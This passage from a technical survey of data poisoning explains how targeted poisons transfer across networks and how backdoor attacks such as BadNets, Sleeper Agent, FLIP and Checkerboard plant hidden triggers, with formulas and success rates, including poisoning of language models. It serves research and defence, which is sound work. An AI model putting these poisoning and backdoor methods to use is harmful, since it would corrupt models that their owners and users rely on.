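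2. The victim's training recipe (learning rate, batch size, random crops and flips) does not undo the effect.
3. A different architecture does not undo it either.
4. The victim's training set contains the poisons and otherwise resembles the attacker's.
5. At test time, the victim's model sees the image of the target that the attacker used, or one close enough to it.

Researchers say a poison "transfers" if it still works after any of several changes, so claims of transfer can mean very different things. Leaving aside changes to the training set, the change can be a new random initialization, training recipe, architecture, or photograph of the target. Most experiments test only one or two of these.

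| Experiment | Random start | Recipe | Architecture | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison, main from-scratch tests | New | Same | Same | Same |
| MetaPoison, changed training settings | New | New | Same | Same |
| MetaPoison, between ResNet20 and VGG13 | New | Same | New | Same |
| Gradient matching, only the victim crops and flips | New | New | Same | Same |
| Gradient matching, ResNet-18 to VGG11 | New | Similar | New | Same |
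| Bullseye Polytope, rotated cars | New | Similar | Same or new | New |
| Cloud AutoML, both tests | New | Hidden | Hidden | Same |

All of these tests involve a new random initialization. A freshly trained network with the surrogate's architecture, not the surrogate itself, is therefore the right baseline for measuring how much an unfamiliar architecture weakens the attack.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

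A poisoning attack can fail even when the victim's network differs from the attacker's only in its weights. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used the attacker's own ResNet-18 as a frozen feature extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights, where they succeeded in 10% of trials, and on four other architectures, where they succeeded in 6% to 9%. Much weaker attacks did about as well on these unfamiliar networks, so the rates are probably close to the minimum, and the comparison can't show whether changing the architecture lowers success further.

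The poisons fail on other networks because the attacker has overfitted them to the surrogate. Some pixel changes help on almost any network, while others depend on quirks of the surrogate, and optimising against only one network doesn't separate the two.

A toy calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that raising a pixel by one unit helps the attack by an amount that varies from network to network, following a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The attacker raises or lowers each pixel by one unit, whichever helps more on average across the surrogates. Raising every pixel would work best on unknown networks, gaining 1 per pixel on average.

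| Number of surrogates | Gain per pixel on the surrogates | Gain per pixel on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An attack made with one surrogate network appears ten times as strong as it is. Adding surrogates makes the attack more effective, even though it appears weaker, until further additions help little.

### A new random start

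The numbers in the toy calculation are invented, but Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of MetaPoison's ensemble. Poisons made on one surrogate were ineffective, but success rose as they added surrogates and levelled off at around 24, the number they use.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether restarting surrogates from new random weights during crafting helps. The poisons succeeded in 51% of victim models without restarts and 60% with them, which they call a modest but significant improvement. If each figure comes from 100 training runs, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

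Poisons made on a single surrogate do not always overfit to it. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to make poisons on one fixed ResNet-18, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16 levels, then trained 80 new networks on them, eight for each of ten targets. When neither the poison-making nor the training used crops or flips, all 80 networks gave the target the attacker's label. In the terms of the toy calculation, gradient matching seems to find changes whose shared part is larger. The reason is unclear. Gradient matching used a fully trained surrogate and twice the perturbation bound of MetaPoison, which uses partly trained surrogates, but no experiment varies these two factors one at a time.

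Geiping and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They cite earlier work on evasion attacks, which found that an adversarial example made on one model is weaker against another the more the two models' gradients differ in direction. Poisons that work through gradients should therefore transfer best between networks with similar gradient directions, and networks trained on the same data often have somewhat similar ones.

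Attackers can also get some of the benefit of a large ensemble from a small one by using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each step. Zhu and colleagues left dropout on while crafting the poisons, so each step used a slightly different version of each surrogate without taking up more memory. Their largest ensemble had 18 surrogates: six architectures, each trained with three dropout rates. For the one target they show, dropout lowered the loss on the victim models, and it did so more for Convex Polytope than for feature collision.

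Dropout makes Bullseye Polytope's loss noisy because the attack requires the target to be at the centre of the poisons, and that centre moves whenever different neurons are off. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore averaged each poison's features over three random dropout draws per surrogate. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points when the victim fine-tuned every layer. The averaging did not help Convex Polytope, which lets the target lie anywhere inside the poisons' convex hull.

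With all of these methods, success still depends partly on luck. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 networks at each poison budget. Nearly all of them classified the target bird as a bird when there were no poisons, and as a dog at a 5% budget. At 0.5%, only some classified it as a dog, although they had all trained on the same data and differed only in their random numbers. The loss on the bird also fluctuated from one training step to the next, so for some of these networks the outcome depended on when training stopped.

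### A new training recipe

Huang and colleagues made poisons with one set of training settings and then changed the victim network's learning rate, batch size and regularisation. They trained 30 victim networks for each of ten target birds. Large changes to the learning rate or batch size lowered the success rate somewhat, as did random crops and flips, but none stopped the attack. They were surprised that it survived the crops and flips, which change an image far more than the poisoning does.

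Gradient matching was much more sensitive. The attack had succeeded on all 80 networks, but its success rate fell to 32.5% when the victim cropped and flipped its images and the attacker had not allowed for it. On CIFAR-10, cropping and flipping shifts images by up to four pixels and mirrors half of them, so a pattern tuned to exact pixel positions no longer lines up with those positions.

The remedy is to also crop and flip the poisons at random during crafting. The crafting program differentiates through these operations to compute how the original pixels should change to suit the cropped or flipped image. This raised success from 32.5% to 91.25%, with standard errors of about 12 and 6 percentage points, and did not require a second surrogate.

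Poisons crafted on an ensemble of eight surrogates, without crops and flips, reached 78.75%. Geiping and colleagues' table lists this result under victims that did not crop and flip, but that is probably a misprint. The listing would mean that eight surrogates did worse than one, and the table's caption presents the augmentation as a replacement for the ensemble. If the victims did crop and flip, the result may also explain why MetaPoison held up so well, since it always uses a large ensemble.

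### A new architecture

Huang and colleagues made poisons on each of three architectures and tested them on the other two. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on VGG13 and a six-layer convolutional network, but poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. They suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations within each batch and may keep the poisons from overfitting. They did not test this by adding batch normalisation to VGG13. They advise attackers to craft poisons on the strongest architecture available.

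Geiping and colleagues measured how well poisons made by gradient matching on one network architecture work on another. They used the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, poisoned 1% of the training data, changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and ran 100 trials for each reported result.

| Surrogates | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
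| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding three more copies of ResNet-18 to the ensemble did not raise the attack's score on VGG11, so the attack had overfitted to the architecture rather than to one set of weights. The ensemble of mixed architectures raised the VGG11 score from 8% to 35%, far more than chance could explain, and did not lower the other scores.

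Geiping and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily overcome not knowing the victim's architecture, which is true if the attacker can list the architectures the victim might use. The mixed ensemble contained all three test architectures, so its 35% result measures transfer to a newly trained VGG11, not to an unfamiliar architecture. Geiping and colleagues also report that poisons made on one common ImageNet network can work on others that the attacker did not use.

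Poisons made on a ResNet worked well on a VGG network in one study and badly in the other, so the two families are not simply incompatible. MetaPoison's test used a large ensemble, an extra colour shift and a single pair of classes, and its victim networks were trained without cropping or flipping the images. Any of these could explain the difference.

Including the victim's architecture among the surrogates does not guarantee success either. When Zhu and colleagues let the victim fine-tune every layer, the version of Convex Polytope that used only the last layer's features never succeeded on ResNet50, even though it was one of the surrogates, and did best on ResNet18, which was not. They think weaker networks are less able to learn to separate the poisons from the target.

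In language models, poisons made on a larger surrogate can work better than poisons made on one the same size as the victim. Bouaziz and colleagues made text poisons on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tested every combination of surrogate and victim. For the smallest victim, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was about $8\times10^{-4}$ with poisons from the smallest surrogate, $2\times10^{-7}$ with poisons from the middle one and $3\times10^{-11}$ with poisons from the largest. The test used only four secrets, each with a one-token response.

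There is less evidence about whether poisons transfer from convolutional networks, such as ResNet and VGG, to vision transformers. *IU* (2026) describes a backdoor attack whose trigger, made with a convolutional network, worked well on other convolutional networks but less well on a transformer, where it succeeded 75.4% of the time with 0.62% of the training data poisoned.

Poisons made in other ways may depend less on the model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned training data for language models works regardless of which model wrote the data and which one trains on it. For targeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues are probably right to list transfer across architectures as an open problem.

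### When the attacker does not know the training set

Most of these experiments give the attacker the victim's training data, which real attackers rarely have. A real attacker's surrogate may be trained on different images from the victim's network, and some of the poisons may never enter the victim's training set.

Zhu et al. and Aghakhani et al. split CIFAR-10 to test how well poisons work when the surrogates and the victim's feature extractor are trained on different images. With no overlap, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope both succeeded in only 20–25% of trials, roughly half their usual rate, and Bullseye Polytope lost nearly all of its advantage over Convex Polytope. Part of the drop may be because the networks in this test also had only half as much training data. When half of the images were shared, Bullseye Polytope again led by about 6 percentage points.

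Even the split with no overlap favors the attacker, because both halves come from the same collection. An attacker who gathers similar pictures from the web would probably get data less like the victim's. Zhu and colleagues found that the poisons transferred better to large networks than to small ones in this test.

Losing some of the poisons matters less, as suggested by the ImageNet attacks in which victims trained on only part of the poisoned data. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisoned dog images together and gave the victim only 500 of them. Surprisingly, these worked better than 500 poisons made as a set from the same 500 photographs. The researchers suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimisation easier, much as extra weights make a network easier to train.

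This result also affects how to read MetaPoison's main figures, because Huang and colleagues varied the budget by drawing subsets from a common set of 5,000 poisons. The 1% results therefore describe an attacker who prepared ten times as many poisons as the victim used.

### Two tests on Google's Cloud AutoML

Google's Cloud AutoML is a commercial service that trains an image classifier on a dataset the customer uploads. Google does not reveal the architecture or the training settings, so poisoning that dataset tests whether the attack works when both are unknown.

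Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poison dogs made on ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. When poisons made up 0.5% of the training data, the attack's success rate was above 15%, and validation accuracy hardly changed. With 20 models, each success adds 5 percentage points, so the rate depends on a handful of models. The success rate is also well below what the same attack achieves on networks whose design the attacker knows.

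Geiping and colleagues uploaded ImageNet, cut to at most 950 images per class to fit the service's size limit. They wanted the trained model to classify a photo of one particular otter as a Labrador retriever. They poisoned 0.1% of the data and allowed pixel values to change by up to 32 levels, four times the usual bound. In five training runs, "Labrador retriever" was the top prediction once and among the top five every time.

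By the usual definition, one of the five runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. All five runs also share one target. The top-five result is more consistent but harder to interpret, because Geiping and colleagues do not report what an unpoisoned AutoML model predicts for this otter. The two tests show that targeted poisoning can work on a commercial service, but not that it works reliably.

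### A new photograph of the target

In nearly every experiment, the target is a fixed image file that the attacker has in advance. But at the airport, the checkpoint takes its own picture of the suitcase, from an angle the attacker does not choose.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with photographs of cars on a full rotation, taken every three to four degrees. They kept the 14 cars that their networks already classified well and tried to have them labelled as frogs. Instead of surrounding the features of one photograph, they placed the poisons around the average of $N$ views:

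$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(t_i).$$

The tests used only photographs from angles that had not been used to make the poisons. With five views, 72 degrees apart, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of these photographs when the victim's features were frozen. This was over 16 percentage points better than with one view, which worked on about a third of them. When the victim fine-tuned every layer, using five views instead of one improved success by 12 points. The number of poisons stayed at five throughout.

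Huang and colleagues similarly changed MetaPoison to average its loss over more than ten random alterations of one target image, and the success rate was still in double digits. Neither test included a different camera or a cluttered background, and both used small images.

### Some targets are much easier than others

The same attack can succeed every time on one target and almost never on another. Huang and colleagues saw this when they used poisoned images of frogs to attack 20 different images of airplanes. They concluded that the choice of target image matters more than the choice of classes.

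*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* measures the spread on a larger scale. It uses gradient matching on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10, trying to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong labels in turn, and trains eight victims for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded on all eight victims for 58.67% of the combinations, but on fewer than 40% of the victims for 17.44% of them.

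Luck in training cannot explain this pattern. If every combination had the same 78.94% chance of success, only about 15% of them would succeed all eight times, and about 1% would succeed less than 40% of the time. The attack almost always succeeds on most targets and usually fails on a sizeable minority, so the 79% average describes neither group well.

To predict which targets are easy, the researchers trained many networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image got its correct label, over $M$ random starts and $N$ epochs:

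$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions for the image}}{M\times N}.$$

Each network makes one prediction after every epoch, for $M\times N$ predictions in total. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is high for images that networks classify correctly from early in training onward. Among airplane images, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

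Clean networks misclassify some images with very low EPA anyway, which makes the attacker's job easier or unnecessary. This can't be the whole explanation, because images that a network was slow to learn stay vulnerable even after it classifies them correctly with high confidence. Another comparison used two groups of airplanes that the finished clean networks classified correctly with over 99% confidence on average. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time on the group with an EPA of 0.925.

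Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the measure's correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14, so it is better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary images. It did not work consistently on TinyImageNet, and the researchers attribute this to the small number of training images per class. The gap between easy and hard targets also depends on the budget. For dogs, attacks with a 1% budget succeeded on at least 96% of both easy and hard targets, while attacks with a 0.1% budget succeeded on 66% of the easy ones and 26% of the hard ones.

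Training more victim networks for each target makes the estimate for that target more precise, but it barely improves the precision of an average over only ten targets. Geiping and colleagues choose their targets at random and compare methods on the same targets, which makes the comparison fairer. They recommend that later researchers draw a larger set of new targets.

An attacker usually cares about one target, so a published average success rate is of limited use. They can learn more by training several new networks on their own poisons. If eight out of eight mislabel the target, a ninth with the same architecture and training recipe probably will too.

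## Backdoor attacks with visible and hidden triggers

A backdoor attacker has to alter the test input but, unlike a targeted attacker, does not need to know it in advance. Cinà and colleagues call the backdoor attacker's goal more ambitious, since any test input with the trigger has to be misclassified. But it can be easier to achieve, because the attacker can choose a trigger that networks learn readily and make it stronger at test time than in the training data.

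### Patched images with changed labels

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the basic attack in *BadNets*. They copied random training images, added a small pattern (the trigger) to each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and put them in the training set. With handwritten digits, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was lit. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

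They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using stickers the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs fell by at most three percentage points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88% to between 76% and 85%, depending on the sticker. A victim who checked each class separately might therefore have noticed the drop.

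Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the network and hands it to the victim, and in some runs they also changed training settings. But an attacker can create a backdoor by controlling only the training data. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary training recipe, about 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, produced a reliable backdoor.

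The network learns the patch because it is the one thing that all the poisons share and the clean images lack. If a frog with a patch is labelled "bird", everything in the picture except the patch still points to "frog", which the network also learns from thousands of clean frog images. The network could memorise each poison separately, but the poisons' gradients add up on the weights that respond to the shared patch. Gu and colleagues found filters in the digit network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger, and groups of neurons deep in the sign network that were active only when a sticker was present. Those neurons still responded after a user retrained the later layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 75% of signs correctly without the sticker and 62% with it.

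### Why honest labels weaken the patch

Mislabelled poisons, such as a patched frog labelled "bird", are easy to detect. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such poisons among 50,000 images, then ranked the training set by the loss of a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons. The attack hardly works if the patch is instead added to real birds and their labels are left unchanged. Even with a quarter of a class patched, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

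The attack fails because the bird already explains the label. In a toy model, the evidence for "bird" is an amount $E$ from the object, plus a weight $w$ if the patch is present. A logistic function turns the total into a probability. A training step on a patched image labelled "bird" then raises $w$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{E+w}},$$

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Let a clear bird have $E=4$ and a clear frog $E=-4$. The backdoor works on clear frogs once $w$ exceeds 4. With steps of size 0.1 and $E$ held fixed, training takes this long:

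| Patched image, labelled "bird" | $E$ | First push on $w$ | Steps until $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear frog | −4 | 0.98 | about 50 |
| Clear bird | 4 | 0.02 | about 29,000 |
| Bird that the model mistakes for something else | −1 | 0.73 | about 240 |

The correctly labelled bird needs almost 600 times as many steps as the mislabelled frog. In a real network $E$ also changes during training, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

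### Making the object harder to learn

Turner and colleagues' solution corresponds to the last row of the table. Before adding the patch, they alter the bird so that a network struggles to recognise it while a person still sees a bird. One way is to turn it into an adversarial example for a separately trained network with weights $\theta$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le 300}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x',\theta),\,y\big),$$

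where $y$ is the correct label. The limit of 300 applies to the overall length of the change. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, it would be about 5 levels each, though single pixels may change by more. The other way uses a generative network, which produces images from lists of numbers. The attacker finds the numbers that best reproduce the bird, moves them 20% of the way towards those for an image of another class, and generates a new picture.

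With 75 adversarially altered and patched images, the attack had a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Accuracy on clean images did not visibly drop.

The adversarial version worked better. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because the generated images are blurry, so the network can fit them by learning only a weak link between patch and label, which cannot override the features of a sharp photograph of a frog at test time. Adversarial changes add features of a wrong class, which the patch must override during training just as it must at test time. A test with random noise supports this explanation. A little noise on the poisons generally strengthened the attack, but heavy noise, which wipes out the object, ruined it.

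Turner and colleagues also checked that the network relied on the patch. Throughout training, its loss on the poisoned images was low with the patch and high without it. When they poisoned every image of a class, the network misclassified all clean test images of that class, because it had learned to recognise the class only by the patch.

Random crops and flips made a patch in one corner useless. Copying the patch into all four corners solved this, and the attack worked better with crops and flips than without them. A fainter patch, which shifts pixels by only 16 levels, needed about 300 poisoned images instead of 75. Using the full-strength patch at test time raised success to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had exceeded 20%.

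### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Even a faint patch gives a reviewer something to find. An attack called Hidden Trigger Backdoor avoids this by borrowing feature collision from *Poison Frogs!*. The attacker pastes the patch on an image from the class they want to attack, which gives $\tilde{s}$. They then alter a base image $b$ from the class whose label they want until its features match. In the form that Schwarzschild and colleagues give, apart from the symbols, the poison is

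$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\|x-b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

A patched image takes the target's place, but the patch never appears in the training data. If the attacker matches many poisons to many patched images, the last layer learns to give the attacker's label to the part of feature space where new patched images also fall.

The attack also inherits collision's weakness, since the attacker must know the victim's feature space. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, found that it succeeded at most about 5% of the time on networks trained from scratch. Their own attack uses gradient matching instead. In the targeted version, the poisons imitate the gradient of one mislabelled target. Here they imitate the average gradient of $K$ patched images $\tilde{s}_k$, all with the attacker's label:

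$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{s}_k,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad \mathcal{A}=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

As before, $g_p$ is the poisons' own training gradient, and the attacker adjusts their pixels for 250 steps to reduce $\mathcal{A}$.

Souri and colleagues made two additions to the method of *Witches' Brew*. They choose as base images those with the largest training gradients, because these move the weights most. They also pause four times during crafting to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data, since the victim will train on the poisons too. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16 levels, both additions mattered:

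| Version of the attack | Success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the same corner | 19% |
| Patch at random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and selected base images | 63% |
| All of these | 85% |

The gain from retraining is surprising because MetaPoison worked better when its surrogates were updated only on clean data. The difference may arise because MetaPoison's look-ahead already includes two training steps on the poisons, whereas plain gradient matching never trains the surrogate on them.

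Success fell to 50% with 100 poisons and 25% with 50. With 500 poisons, tightening the perturbation bound to the usual 8 levels lowered success to 37%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned and a bound of 16, Sleeper Agent succeeded on 44% of patched images with ResNet-18 (22% without retraining) and 41% with MobileNetV2. Targeted gradient matching had reached 80% at the same budget with half the perturbation, but it had to get only one image misclassified per victim, while the hidden backdoor has to work on a whole class of images that the attacker has never seen. Validation accuracy on ImageNet was also 2 to 3 points lower than for clean models, a drop that did not occur on CIFAR-10.

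Souri and colleagues also tested their attack using a mixed group of surrogates that excluded the victim's architecture, which the work on targeted gradient matching had not done.

| Surrogates (CIFAR-10, 1% budget) | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, with retraining | – | 29% | 32% |
| Four networks, none with the victim's architecture | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six networks, including the victim's architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

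A varied ensemble therefore helps against an unfamiliar architecture, although knowing the architecture still helps a lot for two of the three networks. A single VGG11 surrogate reached 57% on ResNet-18, better than a ResNet-18 surrogate did on VGG11. This goes against the advice from the MetaPoison experiments to use the strongest available architecture as the surrogate.

Sleeper Agent can also use base images from every class, like MetaPoison but unlike feature collision. With these images, it reached 42% at a 1% budget and 67% at 3%.

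### Wrong labels on untouched images

A label-only attack is the reverse of a clean-label attack, since it leaves every image genuine and changes only labels. A group of paid annotators on a crowdsourcing platform could carry one out. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes such an attack, called FLIP, which chooses the labels to change by imitating the training of a backdoored network.

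1. Train an "expert" network on conventional poisons, with both the trigger and wrong labels, and save its weights $\theta$ at many points along the way. The victim never receives this network.
2. From one of the saved $\theta$, take one training step on the expert's batch, which leads to $\theta_{\text{exp}}$. From the same $\theta$, take another step on the same batch with the triggers removed and with adjustable labels, which leads to $\theta_{\text{lab}}$. Adjust the labels to reduce

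$$\frac{\|\theta_{\text{lab}}-\theta_{\text{exp}}\|^2}{\|\theta-\theta_{\text{exp}}\|^2}.$$

3. The adjusted labels are probabilities over all classes. Pick the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class, and change their real labels to that class.

Both steps start from the same weights, so if the expert batch has gradient $g_p$ and the relabelled batch has gradient $g_u$, the ratio equals $\|g_p-g_u\|^2/\|g_p\|^2$. FLIP is therefore another form of gradient matching, but it adjusts labels instead of pixels and matches the gradients' lengths as well as their directions.

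When FLIP changed 1,000 labels, or 2% of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained on the data gave the attacker's label to 99.4% of truck images carrying a faint wave pattern. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With a trigger of small patches in the four corners, the attack succeeded 95% of the time after 300 label changes. With a trigger of three altered pixels, it succeeded only 30% of the time, even after 1,500 changes. Genuine images may contain too few features that affect the network as those pixels do.

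It is not obvious why the chosen images work. Jha and colleagues found that relabelling the images whose pixels most resembled the trigger did no better than relabelling random ones, and both methods needed roughly ten times as many changes as FLIP. Labels designed on a ResNet-32 reached 98% on a ResNet-18 with 1,500 changes, so the choice does not depend much on the network. Using one expert worked nearly as well as using 50. The attack weakened more when the attacker knew only part of the training images.

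Checking the labels would expose every example poisoned by FLIP, but inspecting the images would reveal none of them. Neither FLIP nor Sleeper Agent puts the trigger in the training data, so a victim cannot rule out a backdoor by searching the data for a suspicious pattern.

### A trigger from a formula

Turner and colleagues weakened the object so that the network would rely on the patch. An attacker can also leave the object unchanged and use a trigger that is easier to learn. In the toy model above, suppose the patch feature has strength $s$ instead of 1. Training then raises $w$ about $s$ times as fast, and each unit of $w$ contributes $s$ times as much, so the number of steps falls by a factor of $s^2$. With $s=10$, the clear bird needs about 290 steps instead of 29,000.

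Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, look for the pattern that stands out most from natural images when no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. They score a pattern $\delta$ by $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images. The score is high for changes in directions in which natural images vary little. Estimating $\Sigma$ would take data, so they replace its inverse with a simple assumption, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. The attacker then maximises

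$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2\quad\text{with}\quad -1\le g_i\le 1,$$

where $g_i$ is the change at pixel $i$, the first sum covers all horizontal and vertical neighbours, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each squared difference is largest when two neighbours sit at opposite extremes. A checkerboard puts every pair there at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are. The attacker needs no surrogate, no training images and no optimisation to design it.

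Yang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 by adding this pattern, at 10 levels per pixel, to 20 random images of the attacker's class, or 0.04% of the training set. Networks trained on this data gave the attacker's label to 95.7% of triggered test images from other classes, compared with 5.2% for clean networks. With a single poisoned image, the rate was 74%, or 96% if the attacker raised the pattern to 15 levels at test time.

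On 100 classes of ImageNet, the attack reached 84% success with 520 poisons and 16 levels. Those poisons made up 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the images in the attacker's class. With 460 poisons, success was 59%. Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were harder to attack. With 20 poisons, the attack succeeded on 36% of triggered images for one model and 50% for another.

The formula explains only part of this success. Random noise of the same strength succeeded less than 1% of the time, which fits the theory. A pattern computed from the images' actual covariance succeeded 93% of the time when it had to change all three colour channels equally, but only 10% of the time without this restriction, even though removing a restriction cannot lower the best possible score. A pattern can evidently stand out statistically without being easy for a network to learn.

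In the same CIFAR-10 test, Sleeper Agent and the attack by Turner and colleagues both stayed below 1%. The test used only 20 poisons, far fewer than these attacks were designed for. Unlike Sleeper Agent, Checkerboard also places its trigger in the training data, and strong blurring removes most of its effect.

### A theory of why so few poisons are enough

How much stronger must a trigger be when poisons are rarer? Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, answer this exactly for a very small model. The data form two classes, each a Gaussian cloud with the same spread. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts it by a trigger of strength $\alpha$, and changes its labels, so the attack is not clean-label. The model is a single neuron with a quadratic term, trained by least squares:

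$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c .$$

If $\beta=0$, the model is linear and cannot learn new features. When poisons are rare, they tilt $w$ by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input lies a further $\alpha$ along the same direction, so its score shifts by about $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep the attack equally successful, the attacker needs

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}.$$

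Now let the quadratic term respond to the trigger's direction. The poisons make $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the term multiplies this by another $\alpha^2$ on a triggered input. The shift is then about $\pi\alpha^4$, and the attacker needs only

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}.$$

If the attacker uses a hundredth as many poisons, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model but about three times as strong for the model with a learned feature. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, so it is tiny when poisons are rare. Learning features helps both the attacker and the victim because the model can build a detector for whatever predicts the label.

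The theory assumes part of what it is meant to explain, because Seddik and Seddik point the quadratic term at the trigger in advance. When they trained the direction as well, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum, which makes the assumption reasonable. Their check of the two exponents on image datasets is more limited, because they gave the small model only artificial Gaussian data with each dataset's means and covariance, not the images themselves. A separate comparison does support the general trend, since neural networks that learned features needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features.

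Seddik and Seddik also connect their result to the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes. The formula does not predict that finding, because under it a fixed number of poisons would still need a trigger ten times as strong if the dataset grew 10,000-fold.

### Where a backdoor begins and ends

Gu and colleagues define a trigger broadly, as any attacker-chosen property that an input either has or lacks. Being a particular photograph is such a property, so under this definition every targeted attack is a backdoor whose trigger is a single image.

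The definition doesn't address whether the attacker can add the property to another input, which matters in practice. An attacker can put a sticker on any suitcase but can't turn a stranger's suitcase into the one in the target photograph. If a trigger must be something the attacker can add to other inputs, then a fixed target image is not a trigger. Neither is the property of being a red traffic light in Jian and Yang's attack on vision-language models, even though that attack covers a whole category of images.

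A hat can serve as a trigger if the attacker can wear it. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) gives the similar example of a face recognition model that reacts to a specific facial tattoo. If the hat is common, the model will misidentify uninvolved people who wear it, and the error may show up in validation. Correctly labelled photographs of people in the same hat would also counteract the poisons during training. A rare hat is therefore a better trigger. Gu and colleagues avoided the same problem with their digit images by checking that the corner they used for the trigger was dark in every clean image.

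Seddik and Seddik show that a trigger pointing from one class towards the other can push inputs across the decision boundary of a network trained without poisons. This is evasion, and they do not count it as a backdoor. The two are easier to confuse when an attacker strengthens the trigger at test time, so a backdoor's success rate means little without a clean network's rate on the same triggered images.

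A backdoor attack does not have to target a specific label. In a test on traffic signs, Gu and colleagues gave each poisoned image a random wrong label. The network's accuracy was 86% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the sticker. The attacker could make the network misclassify almost any sign, but only by putting a sticker on it.

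## Availability attacks: lowering accuracy on everything

Researchers use the term "availability attack" for two different problems. In one, the attacker adds or alters a few percent of the training data. In the other, someone alters nearly all the data. That person is usually the data's owner, who wants to publish pictures without letting others train on them. On CIFAR-10, altering every training image can cut a network's accuracy from 95% to 20%, while altering 3% of them usually lowers it by only a few percentage points.

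### Why a small share of poisons struggles

An availability attack has to change thousands of predictions, and the clean data contain many examples that move each prediction back towards the correct label. Most clean examples have little effect on the single prediction that a targeted attack has to change.

Weights that make a network inaccurate are easy enough to find, but getting ordinary training to end at them is hard. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) overwrote the weights of a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Changing the weights by half their overall size cut accuracy by 25 percentage points. An earlier poisoning attack had changed the weights more, by 74%, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

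Training settles only where the average gradient over the whole training set is zero. Let $w$ be the weights the attacker wants, $g_c(w)$ the average gradient of the clean examples at those weights, $g_p(w)$ the average gradient of the poisons, and $r$ the number of poisons per clean example. The attacker needs

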